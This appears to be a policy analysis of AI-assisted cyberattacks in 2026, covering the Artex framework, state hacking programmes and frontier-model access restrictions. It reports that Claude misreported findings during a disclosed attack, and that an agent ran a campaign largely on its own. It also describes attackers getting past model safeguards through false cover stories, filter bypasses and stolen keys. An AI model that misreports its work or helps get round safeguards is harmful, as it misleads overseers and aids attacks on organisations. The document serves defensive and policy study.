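The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), published on 24 November, is the most thorough official account of the attacks. It reports that AI-assisted attacks have risen markedly since September, that Artex is the framework getting the most attention, and that the attackers exploit nothing new. According to Faisal's (2026) summary in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*, the agents also use common security software that gives attackers no new abilities. Some attacks caused downtime, and others gave attackers a foothold for later work by agents or people.

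Agents let attackers search more than they could before, because an agent works faster than a person, tries every possibility, learns at once from a failed attempt and costs little to run. The NCSC says an agent can find in minutes a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years. The FBI adds that Artex is good at finding systems that get little attention, such as supplier portals, old services and staff applications.

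American officials reached the same conclusion. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) says the frameworks change the speed and scale of attacks, but not the techniques attackers use or the flaws they target. *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* (Otto, 2026) describes similar alerts from Switzerland, Italy and Germany.

The simple attacks of autumn show that many targets were easy, but they are weaker evidence of what the attackers' models could have done against hard ones. Over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations. Martin reports that in most of these cases they too got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials. Even a frontier model doesn't need to look for a zero-day once it has found a working password.

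### Failed attempts and noisy agents

Artex may be dangerous despite Storm-0940's failures, because an attacker can do well with a low success rate when attempts take little effort. Suppose a crew working by hand attacks ten organisations a month and gets into two. With a framework, it attacks 1,000 a month and gets into 2% of them. It now has 20 victims a month instead of two, even though its success rate has fallen by nine-tenths.

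A framework like Artex mainly raises N, the number of attempts, in the formula for harm prevented, so any difference between a frontier model and a commodity one matters more. If the better model raises the success rate by one percentage point, it adds one victim over 100 attempts and 100 victims over 10,000. Artex could therefore increase the value of restricting frontier models, provided its users would connect a frontier model if they could.

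The attacks were also easy to notice. *Microsoft: China’s Salt Typhoon hackers are using Artex* (Greig, 2026) reports that Artex does nothing by default to hide its activity. It sends many varied requests faster than any person could, which Microsoft considers the most reliable sign that Artex is in use.

But noticing an attack helps only if somebody responds in time. A company whose staff read the night's alerts at nine in the morning may have lost control of its accounts hours earlier. *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the FBI wants basic responses, such as cancelling a stolen credential or isolating a machine, to happen automatically, with staff reviewing them afterwards. Large organisations can probably set this up much sooner than small ones.

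The noise matters most to spies who need to stay hidden for years, and the current version of Artex suits them poorly. The NCSC warns that future frameworks may be designed for greater stealth.

### People still choose the targets

Artex automates most of an intrusion, but people choose the targets and supervise the agents. This was also true of the Chinese campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. According to Paul, Weiss' *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large scale AI orchestrated cyberattack*, operators chose the targets and spent at most 20 minutes on key phases in which Claude worked for several hours.

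One person can now start hundreds of attacks, so the need for human direction limits their number less than it once did. It has more effect on the kind of attack. A group willing to attack any vulnerable company needs little judgment to choose one, but someone who wants to damage a country has to know which organisations matter, and a framework that attacks targets indiscriminately doesn't supply that knowledge.

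Even the simple kind of choice may not need a person. On 30 July the security firm Palo Alto Networks described a campaign that ran on a DeepSeek model and a different free framework. UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* reports that the operator sent one instruction by phone message and left. The agent then picked a software product to attack by weighing how serious its flaw was against how many people used it. The agent also exposed the whole operation by mistake, which let the researchers study it.

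The FBI says Artex lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex operations against many targets. That is plausible, given what the man in Addis Ababa did with Claude and Codex. But most of the named users are established groups, though that may only be because security firms are better at recognising groups they already follow.

The groups' quick adoption of Artex fits Horowitz's theory, since the tool was free and they could add it to their existing work without reorganising. State groups took it up about as quickly as criminals did. How a group was organised may still have determined what it could do with Artex, but it did little to slow the tool's spread.

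### Did restriction fail, or did the delay run out?

Critics of restriction can read the episode as confirming that it is pointless to restrict the best models while cheap models that suffice for attacks are freely available. Anthropic kept Mythos for vetted users and OpenAI limited Astra's strongest hacking abilities, but attacks increased. Attackers used a cheap model on old weaknesses, as Uren had said they could.

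Supporters of restrictions can answer that the attackers were using abilities that frontier models had gained four to seven months earlier, by AISI's estimate of the lag. In late 2025, Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* noted that AI attacks still required specialised tooling, human operators or jailbreaks. The Chinese group that Anthropic caught had to pose as a legitimate security firm to get Claude's help. By August 2026, an attacker could download the tooling for free and connect it to a model whose safeguards were easy to get past. On this view, organisations would have faced attacks like these earlier if frontier models had answered every request.

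Nine months passed between Anthropic's disclosure and the first known malicious use of Artex. We can't credit all of that delay to restriction. Anthropic sold Claude to the general public in 2025, so attackers faced refusals and account bans, which stopped only some of them. Attackers also lacked a convenient framework. If somebody had published Artex in 2025, attackers might have connected Claude to it using stolen keys and false cover stories, and the increase might have come sooner.

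The timing doesn't show whether cheap, capable models or a convenient framework caused the increase in attacks, because both arrived within months of each other. DeepSeek V4-Pro came out in the spring and Artex in the summer, and the NCSC dates the increase to September. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra that month, but attackers preferred DeepSeek, so Astra is an unlikely cause.

The critics' reading seems right about the attacks themselves. By autumn 2026, no restriction on a frontier model could have done much to stop attacks that DeepSeek Flash could carry out. The supporters' reading fits the year before better, when attackers who wanted the same help had to deceive a provider that could ban them. But the NCSC says ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen, so if restriction did give defenders more time, many organisations hadn't used it to fix even well-known weaknesses.

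Under either reading, the case for restricting today's best models depends on whether they enable attacks that DeepSeek Flash cannot carry out. The Astra models' success on AISI's Zero Energy network suggests that they do.

However, the reported breaches of intelligence agencies suggest that attackers may not always need this ability to reach a well-defended organisation. An agency with a well-protected main network can still have a neglected supplier portal, which Artex is good at finding. If the reports are right, attackers can already use commodity models to do some of the serious damage that supporters associate with frontier models. How much damage they can do depends on what they can reach from the neglected system, which is not yet clear from the reports.

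Artex will also help attackers adopt the next capable model faster. Before they could use DeepSeek in this way, somebody had to build a framework around it. When an open-weight model with Astra's abilities appears, which the NCSC expects during 2027, attackers can connect it to the copies of Artex they already have. The time between such a model's release and its first use in attacks could then shrink from months to days.

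## State hacking programmes before and after AI agents

State hackers took up Artex about as quickly as criminals did, but some states have aims that few criminals share, such as keeping hidden access to a rival's power grid for years. State units accounted for most of the harm that a restriction prevented in the earlier invented example, so the case for restricting frontier models depends heavily on whether better models help those units. Scholars who studied state hacking before AI agents had reason to doubt that they would, because a state programme's greatest need was seldom better tools.

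### What a cyber force needed before AI

In *No Shortcuts* (2022), the political scientist Max Smeets asked why so many states had set up military cyber forces and so few had achieved much with them. He named five things that a force needs:

- people, who include testers, system administrators, analysts and lawyers as well as developers and the operators at the keyboard
- exploits, for either known vulnerabilities or zero-days
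- tools, such as the malware that operators use once they are inside
- infrastructure, meaning both the servers from which they run an attack and the practice networks on which they train and test
- organisation, which covers who approves an operation and how the force works with the country's intelligence agencies

People and organisation are the scarcest of the five. A state can buy an exploit from a broker, but it can't buy a staff with years of experience working together. Smeets also thinks outsiders overestimate the importance of zero-days, since operators often get in without one.

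Stuxnet, the best-known state cyberattack, shows how demanding state hacking can be. The malicious program came to light in 2010, and most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel. It changed the speed of uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran until some of them broke, while operators saw normal readings. Its developers had to learn the exact setup of the plant's equipment, get the program into a site with no internet connection, and test it, apparently on real centrifuges of the same type. Iran lost about 1,000 centrifuges and soon replaced them. In *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013), the political scientist Jon Lindsay argued that weapons this hard to prepare slightly increase the power of strong states over weak ones.

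Rebecca Slayton (2017), in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, found that Stuxnet very likely cost the attackers much more than it cost Iran. She also estimated that each side saw the benefits of its own effort as roughly a hundred times the cost, so cost probably had little influence on either side's decisions. If she is right, a tool that halved the cost would hardly have made the United States and Israel more likely to attack. The tool might have mattered to a state that otherwise couldn't have mounted such an attack.

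Slayton's point about cost applies to *precise* physical effects, and crude ones can be much cheaper. In October 2026 attackers hit refrigeration systems in French supermarkets. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said the attacks showed how easily hostile actors could exploit civilian infrastructure (ABC News, *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure*, 2026). Switching off a refrigerator takes far less knowledge than making a centrifuge fail slowly without anybody noticing.

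### Early reports from OpenAI and Google

In February 2024 OpenAI closed accounts belonging to five groups linked to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. It concluded that GPT-4 gave them little they couldn't get from ordinary public tools. Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025) found that state hackers were working faster but had gained no new abilities. Iranian groups were the heaviest state users of Google's Gemini models. In October 2025 OpenAI still described attackers as adding AI to their old methods.

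In November 2025, Google reported a case directly relevant to the substitution argument. APT28, a Russian military intelligence unit and one of the world's most experienced hacking groups, had used malware against Ukraine that sent requests to a language model during the attack and ran the commands it returned. The malware used Qwen2.5-Coder, a small, free Chinese open-weight model well behind the frontier, which it accessed through Hugging Face. This model was sufficient because the job was simple, mainly gathering information about the machine and copying documents.

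### The Chinese operation that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity by what it believes was a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had connected Claude Code to ordinary, freely available hacking tools. It targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a small number of them.

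Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work. People stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each campaign, for example to approve the move from scouting to exploitation or to decide what to steal. They also had to catch Claude's mistakes, such as reporting passwords that didn't work and presenting public information as a secret discovery.

If people do only 10–20% of the work, the same staff could in principle run five to ten times as many campaigns. But that figure is a share of tasks, and the tasks left to people required judgment. People also built the framework. The scarce staff in Smeets's account may be the same people who do the remaining tasks.

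Outside researchers couldn't check much of this, because Anthropic published none of the technical traces that would let others look for the same attackers. Although Chinese models were available, a Chinese state group used an American model whose maker could monitor the group and ban it, most likely because Claude was enough better to be worth the risk. By October 2026, other Chinese groups were connecting Artex to DeepSeek, so the reason for taking that risk had weakened within about a year, at least for attacks of that kind.

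### A Russian group and a Chinese-speaking one

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes two espionage operations among the cases the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic calls the first group GTG-20006 and says its attribution is consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, which Western governments link to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

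The group was mostly interested in Ukraine and drones. It exported the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and stole the complete development software for a drone's vision system. It then spent several days using AI to work out how that system was built, including the parts list, the suppliers and an unannounced product. It also broke into at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi to send malware to particular guests, and took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa.

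AI contributed to every stage of this work. People chose each target and otherwise intervened mostly to revise the agents' written instructions.

The second group, GTG-10007, consisted of Chinese speakers who probably live in Changsha. Two were undergraduates, and one was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at a Chinese security company. They targeted about 50 organisations and collected foreign military documents of the kind China's intelligence services want. Anthropic doesn't call the group state-sponsored. Its members did their hands-on hacking only against victims inside China, which would be odd for an agency that spies on other countries. They may have been building a portfolio for future employers, or working for a contractor.

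In all the hacking cases, the attackers used Claude Haiku, Sonnet or Opus. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with Fable or Mythos. The safeguards may have turned state hackers away, or the hackers may have been satisfied with Opus. Fable 5 had also been out for less than three months when the period ended.

### North Korea's uneven adoption

North Korea's hacking groups differ in how far they have adopted AI. Microsoft's *Tracking AI adoption in North Korean threat actor tradecraft* (2026), summarised in IntelFusions' *North Korea's hackers have woven AI into daily operations* (2026), ranks the most active groups on a four-stage scale. Three have reached the top stage, where they use AI throughout their workflow. Four are one stage below, one is two stages below, and none is still only experimenting.

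All three leading groups bring in money. Jade Sleet steals cryptocurrency, while Jasper Sleet and Coral Sleet place North Korean IT workers in foreign companies under false names. Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026) explains that such groups gain so much from AI because they need to invent many identities and maintain them for a long time at low cost. In one week in June 2026, Jade Sleet posed as recruiters for three fake companies, each with its own website addresses and social media profiles.

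This fits the idea in adoption-capacity theory that an organisation adopts what suits its view of its main job, but only partly, because Sapphire Sleet also steals cryptocurrency and is only at the second-highest stage.

State hackers adopted AI agents quickly. In March, Microsoft had seen state and criminal groups try agents, but not at scale, and thought that unreliability and operational risk were limiting their use. By late October, the North Korean groups Onyx Sleet and Pearl Sleet were using Artex, though Microsoft still judged that people directed North Korea's operations. The models behind most of this activity are unknown. In one campaign, Microsoft inferred that the attackers had used AI because they had made more than 100 PDF files to deceive particular targets, and the metadata showed that dozens were created within minutes.

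The lowest-ranked group, Emerald Sleet, may be further along in adopting AI than its ranking suggests. TechRadar's *Experts warn North Korean hackers are increasingly using AI* reported in August that the group, which other researchers call Kimsuky, ran AI tools locally to avoid monitoring. Investigators found signs of extensive AI work across its infrastructure. Anyone who judges adoption by what reaches victims or hosted services will underestimate a group that keeps its AI on its own machines.

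### Which of the five elements AI has made cheaper

The clearest change is in exploit development. GTG-10007 ran a nearly automatic search for flaws in network appliances, the devices that manage and protect a company's connections. Agents loaded an appliance's software into a program that turns machine code back into readable code. They guessed where a flaw might be, wrote an exploit and tested it on a copy in the group's lab, revising and retesting it if it failed. One workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Through the same research, the group also found several unknown flaws in a major security product, confirmed them in its lab, and produced working exploits for several families of appliances.

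Anthropic calls that month's zero-days "possible", and some may not have been real. Appliances are also often easier to break than a browser such as Chrome. Still, a small group that included students did this with models that anyone could buy, so finding zero-days no longer requires a restricted model. Restricting Mythos or Astra withholds the ability to find harder ones.

Tools have become cheaper too. Hackers used to write malware, use it until security companies learned to recognise it, and then pay developers to write a replacement. GTG-20006 had agents test its malware against security products, then change and rebuild it until the products no longer detected it. Anthropic concludes that attackers can now, "at least in theory", replace their tools faster than defenders can learn to detect them. But defenders can still detect malware from what it does on the network, even if antivirus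 software doesn't recognise it.

How much AI agents help with infrastructure depends on whether it is digital. GTG-20006's agents researched and registered website addresses and set up the servers that sent its phishing emails. Practice networks are also cheaper if they consist of software, as GTG-10007's lab did. But a team planning another Stuxnet would still have to find or build a hall of working centrifuges, which no language model can supply.

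AI agents reduce the number of people needed, though this is harder to measure. Anthropic says the Russian group ran a campaign that would once have needed a team of operators, and its agents sorted hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data, work that analysts and translators used to do. AI also supplied some of the engineering knowledge needed to understand a stolen drone system. This matters for Smeets's argument because specialists in a target's technology are among the hardest people to recruit.

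Anthropic goes further and says that intent, not sophistication, is now the main difference between state hackers and criminals. Its cases don't fully support this. They show criminals and hacktivists breaking into many organisations at once and stealing data quickly, but not staying hidden in one important network for years or producing a precise physical effect. Anthropic also acknowledges that a person directed every step of the operations behind several of the most serious break-ins.

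Savings on organisation have the least evidence. GTG-10007's agents kept target lists, stolen passwords and standing instructions from one session to the next, and a lead agent divided the work among others. Thirteen more agents collected documents on a schedule, and other software summarised and scored what they found. These tasks are part of the work of middle managers and clerks in an intelligence service.

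AI agents don't remove the need for officials to decide who is allowed to do what. When the US military attacked the Islamic State's online media in 2016, officials argued over whether to warn the allied countries where some of the servers were located. An agent could have drafted the memos, but officials would still have had to settle the argument. States that care less about allies or law have fewer such arguments, so AI may speed up their operations more.

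If these savings are typical, Stuxnet's developers would save on exploits and malware today. They would save much less on learning how the plant worked, getting the malware inside and testing it on real machines. AI has lowered the cost of the work that states could already buy, but only some of the work that they had to do themselves.

### Which states gain most from a frontier model

Suppose an operation takes ten people, eight to do the technical work and two to direct it, and agents reduce the technical staff to one. The operation then takes three people. The table shows how many operations three states could run at once. All the numbers are invented.

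| Staff | Operations before agents | Operations with agents |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 300 | 1,000 |
| 30 | 3 | 10 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 |

The largest state gains by far the most operations, if it has 700 more targets worth attacking. The smallest gains only one, but it can now do something it couldn't do before. That gain depends on its two directors being competent, which Smeets would doubt.

How much restriction hinders a state depends on what it would use instead of the frontier model. China has the most alternatives, since the strongest open-weight models are Chinese and its hackers may have unpublished versions. In 2025 the NCSC expected skilled attackers to adapt models or build their own to find and exploit flaws. Moonshot's removal of hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro would be a small obstacle to a government that can train the skill back in. Restricting American models therefore probably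 delays China by no more than the measured lag.

China could also do serious damage without AI agents. According to Greig, the Salt Typhoon group's 2024 break-ins at American telephone companies allegedly gave it access to communications from the phones of Donald Trump and JD Vance. A frontier model lets such a programme work faster and at larger scale, but it may not open up many targets that the programme couldn't already reach.

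Russia and North Korea have skilled hackers but no AI companies near the frontier. GTG-20006 had built its operation around Claude, so losing its accounts must have delayed it. It could rebuild around a Chinese open-weight model, which APT28 had already used for a simpler task. Restriction probably hinders these states most, because they can use a frontier model well and would have to replace it with one several months behind. If they move to open-weight models, AI providers also lose the ability to monitor what they do.

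They are also good at getting around restrictions. Jasper Sleet specialises in passing identity checks and getting hired by foreign companies. A worker it placed at a company with access to Mythos might be able to use the model without defeating any filter, though nobody has reported such a case. Country-wide blocks are even weaker. Anthropic blocks access from Iran, but Iranian state propagandists got around this with foreign phone numbers and VPNs, which disguise a user's location.

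States with small programmes have the most to learn from a model, but many already buy spyware and intrusion services from private companies. The NCSC thought it almost certain that these companies would build AI into their products, and Anthropic's September report lists commercial spyware vendors among those who misused Claude. A restriction that stops a small state's own hackers might therefore achieve little unless it also stops the state's suppliers. Suppliers may be easier to stop, because they need reliable access for years and have a business to lose.

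States with mid-level hacking programmes probably gain the most from a frontier model, though this is an inference from a handful of cases. No government has published a comparison of what its hackers can do with a frontier model and with a commodity one.

### What the NCSC expects by 2028

The NCSC now sees more danger from AI, but its view of who benefits has changed little. In *Impact of AI on cyber threat*, published in January 2024, it predicted that AI would affect the threat unevenly. In 2025 it said that only highly capable states had the investment, good training data and expertise needed to make full use of AI in advanced operations. It also thought fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027.

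The NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* extends the forecast to 2028, and the agency's annual review, published in November 2026, covers the same period. Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*, reports two of the main judgements. The NCSC thinks it "highly likely" that China, Russia and other states will routinely use AI in hacking to achieve their geopolitical goals by 2028, and equally likely that somebody will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure. "Highly likely" means a probability of about 80–90% on the scale British intelligence analysts use.

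Horne named China as the state "best positioned" to use AI against British infrastructure, according to The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026). That agrees with Lindsay's view that hacking favours the strong. China, which the NCSC judges the most dangerous state, also has the best substitutes for American models.

The NCSC expects states to use AI mostly for familiar attacks. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) says AI probably won't change what hostile actors want but is highly likely to make them faster and more efficient. The annual review forecasts that AI will scale up existing techniques more than it will find new flaws. ITPro's *Hostile states behind three-quarters of UK critical infrastructure attacks* quotes Horne as saying that attackers are highly likely to use AI by 2028 against "known vulnerabilities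 in legacy technology" in critical infrastructure. Power stations and waterworks often run equipment for decades, and some of it is hard to update without stopping the plant.

Although this forecast warns about hostile states, it gives critics of restriction some support, because a commodity model is often enough to exploit an old flaw. But attackers still have work to do after they break in. The British government and the EU blamed Russia's security service, the FSB, for a failed attack on Poland's energy grid in December 2025 that could have left 500,000 people without power in winter. A better model might or might not help a state with the steps after entry, and no public test of a frontier model settles this.

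The forecast may also be out of date. The annual review covers the year to 31 August 2026, which ended before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and the NCSC issued its December warning. The NCSC's 2025 judgment about automated attacks also looks doubtful, since Astra broke into AISI's hardened network by itself, although nobody was defending it. In the week before the annual review, governments and companies were rushing to fix two critical flaws that researchers had found with AI's help in PHP, a programming language behind about 70% of websites. This shows that AI can help find new flaws, but it doesn't contradict the NCSC's judgment that attackers will more often use old ones.

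### What public reporting cannot show

All this evidence comes from operations that somebody noticed, and fast, noisy agents are easier to notice than patient spies. Suppose that states run 20 noisy intrusions and 20 quiet ones, and that investigators discover 80% of the noisy ones and 10% of the quiet ones. They would find 16 noisy intrusions and two quiet ones, and would wrongly conclude that states run eight times as many noisy intrusions as quiet ones. The apparent dominance of fast, simple attacks in 2026 could partly reflect this difference in detection.

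AI companies' records of state hackers have the same gaps as their records of criminals, because a company sees only its own users, and only until it bans them. Anthropic also chose its September cases because they were notable, so the cases don't show what a typical state user does.

Some of the most valuable uses of AI wouldn't show up on a victim's network. A state can use a model in a closed laboratory to search a copy of a power company's software for flaws, then have an experienced operator exploit one by hand. The victim's records might show the exploit, but not how the state found the flaw. Public reporting therefore probably understates AI's role in finding zero-days more than its role in phishing, where mass-produced emails leave many traces.

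American companies publish most of the reports on state hacking with AI, and they say very little about American, British or Israeli operations. Those countries' programmes may be the best at using frontier models, and some may have help from the models' developers. Because these programmes are largely missing from the known cases, states appear to use AI mainly to steal email, identities and cryptocurrency.

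The missing evidence matters most for the attacks that most worry supporters of restriction. A state that plants hidden access in a power grid for use in a crisis succeeds only while nobody finds it. No public case of this kind involves a frontier model, which is what we would expect if restriction were working, if states didn't need such a model, or if they were using one undetected.

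## What the restrictions of 2026 kept out, and what defenders did with the time

Restricted models are almost absent from public accounts of attacks, but restriction is only one possible reason. Two episodes in 2026 help test that explanation. From April, Anthropic and OpenAI offered vetted defenders first access to their models' strongest hacking abilities, and in June US export controls cut off nearly everyone's access to two Anthropic models for 18 days. Companies and governments have published a fair amount about what defenders gained and lost, but much less is known about what attackers would have done with the models.

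### What Glasswing's members found and fixed

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, it gave about 50 organisations access and promised up to $100 million in usage credits. The model had already found serious flaws that people and automated tools had missed for years. Anthropic described a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which many other programs use to handle video. Automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without catching it.

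By 22 May the members had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many of the world's websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla may have searched harder the second time, so we can't credit the whole difference to the model.

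Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. Its figures for these projects follow the flaws from discovery to repair.

| Step, as of 22 May | High- or critical-severity flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Assessed by security firms or Anthropic staff | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real flaws | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
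| Fixed | 75 |

(The 530 include about 175 that nobody had assessed, because some maintainers asked to see findings straight away.)

Maintainers had fixed 14% of the serious flaws reported to them, and more than 4,000 others were still waiting for a person to review them. It was early, since Anthropic normally gives maintainers 90 days before it publishes a flaw. But a serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't write fixes fast enough.

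Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic expected people to trust figures it wouldn't explain. He also denied that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. His complaint about patching is fair for the open-source projects, but not for Firefox. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold the details of unfixed flaws, but this leaves outsiders unable to check the total of 10,000. The evidence is mixed on whether Mythos is better at finding flaws. Anthropic says that many public models can find large numbers of them, and that Mythos Preview stands out at finding the most sophisticated flaws and exploiting them.

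A public model also did much of the fixing. In three weeks, customers of Claude Security used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws, 28 times as many as the 75 in the table. The two counts aren't equivalent, because the 2,100 may include minor flaws. Anthropic says the customers patched more because they were fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. If so, the speed of repair depended less on having the restricted model than on having staff who could change the code.

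### Who got access, and to what

On 2 June Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also got access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes how others had spent two months lobbying for a place.

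The programme was still tiny compared with the need. Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Even if only 200,000 need them, the programme's 200 members made up 0.1% of that total. Many members write software that others use, so their fixes can protect far more people than the members themselves, but only if those people install the fixes.

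OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes a different kind of restriction, with three levels of access. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses to write an exploit for a published flaw, but the same model will write one for a vetted defender to test whether a fix works. GPT-5.5-Cyber will also run the exploit against a live system, but only for authorised testers. OpenAI says it trained this version mainly to refuse less, and did not intend it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5.

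OpenAI was therefore selling the ability to everyone and using safeguards to restrict its use, whereas Anthropic had withheld the whole model in April. An attacker who got past the filters on GPT-5.5 would have had nearly everything OpenAI was withholding, while an attacker who wanted Mythos Preview first had to break into a member's systems. The Decoder judged GPT-5.5-Cyber roughly equal to Mythos in tests of attacking ability. So about two weeks after Glasswing began, the public could buy a model of similar ability, restricted only by its safeguards. Since June, Anthropic has used much the same approach as OpenAI with Fable and Mythos.

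OpenAI's announcement gives no count of flaws found or fixed, so we can't compare the results of the two programmes.

Both companies later widened access. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic added a $35 million fund of usage credits for open-source developers who fix flaws. Anthropic has run a verification scheme since October and aims to answer applicants within seven business days, according to its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Independent researchers can apply only for the Defense Access tier. For the highest tier, Anthropic reviews each new organisation together with the US government, so a foreign hospital's access may now depend partly on officials in Washington.

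### The export controls of June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Amazon researchers soon reported that they had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used it to identify software flaws, and their report reached the government. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from both models. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer (2026). It switched off both models worldwide and left its others running (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026).

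Lawyers questioned whether the department had the authority to do this. Its own published opinions from 2009 to 2014 held that using software remotely is not an export, as long as no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. A legal technology firm with staff in Canada sued to overturn the order.

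On 26 June a second letter let named organisations and their foreign staff use Mythos 5. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on security policy, counted about 100 such organisations, all American. Fable stayed blocked. On the same day OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners first, at the government's request. The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. According to Bove (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had spent the two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

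Security leaders from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Sophos said the order hurt defenders more than attackers, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* quotes a warning that blunt restrictions slow patching and split up teams that include foreign staff. No one has published a count of the fixes the order delayed. Fable had been out for only three days, so few teams can have come to depend on it, and defenders could still use Claude Opus 4.8.

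Foreign defenders lost more. The EU had negotiated for weeks for access to Mythos and lost it days after Anthropic offered it, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). An ally that can suddenly lose access to a tool has a reason to build its defences on a weaker one that it controls.

No published evidence shows that the order stopped an attack. Anthropic later tested other models on the flaws in Amazon's report and published the results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Several less capable models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model tested, even Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the one exploit in the report. If that is right, the commodity model succeeded as often as the frontier model at everything that had alarmed the government, and the order prevented no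 harm, even before counting any harm to defenders.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. The government could also answer that a technique that reveals something harmless now might later reveal something dangerous. During the shutdown, Anthropic trained a new filter that stops the reported technique more than 99% of the time, and it might have moved more slowly without the pressure. The filter also blocks harmless programming requests more often, so legitimate users still faced some restrictions after the order ended.

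### The earlier fight over intrusion software

*Policy Pulse* wrote that the episode was starting to resemble an earlier fight over export controls, which security researchers had won. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 countries that coordinate their export controls, agreed to control the systems used to create, deliver or operate "intrusion software", mainly because companies were selling spyware to repressive governments. The Commerce Department proposed a strict American version in 2015. Researchers objected that they might need a licence to tell a foreign colleague or software maker about a flaw. The department dropped the proposal, and in 2017 the member countries exempted disclosing flaws and responding to attacks. The United States adopted its own version in 2021.

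Both sets of controls restricted defenders because security teams are international and work with the same information as attackers. Neither covered material that anyone could already download. The Wassenaar rules exempt software in the public domain, and Reddie (2026) notes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that open-weight models have so far escaped export restrictions because nobody can contain them once they are published.

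The earlier controls were easier to apply, though. A spyware company has a few government customers and knows who they are, so officials can review individual sales. Anthropic had a vast number of users and no quick way to learn their nationality. But it could switch off a hosted model within hours and restore it later, while a spyware company can't reliably recall a program it has delivered.

Katie Moussouris, a security researcher who helped renegotiate the Wassenaar wording, argued in June that any fix for the reported weakness would make the model less useful to defenders, according to Axios. The new filter's effect on ordinary programming suggests she was at least partly right. In 2017 the negotiators could exempt defensive activities because a person who discloses a flaw behaves differently from one who sells spyware, but a filter that receives only a request has less information to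 distinguish them.

### Stolen keys, resellers and a contractor

Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reports that members of a private online forum gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it and were still using it two weeks later. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. According to Fortune (2026), the group guessed the model's location from information that other hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training company. The members reportedly didn't use the model for attacks, but a foreign intelligence service might have found the same way in.

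Each new member is also another organisation that could leak access. Suppose each has a 1% chance of doing so in a given year (an invented figure). If leaks are independent, the chance of at least one that year is 39% with 50 members and 87% with 200. A provider that widens access to help more defenders should therefore expect leaks and be able to detect and stop them.

Access leaks more often through stolen API keys, the codes that let software use a customer's account. Anthropic describes criminals linked to the ShinyHunters extortion group who used a victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign against European political parties, media and think tanks using only stolen keys.

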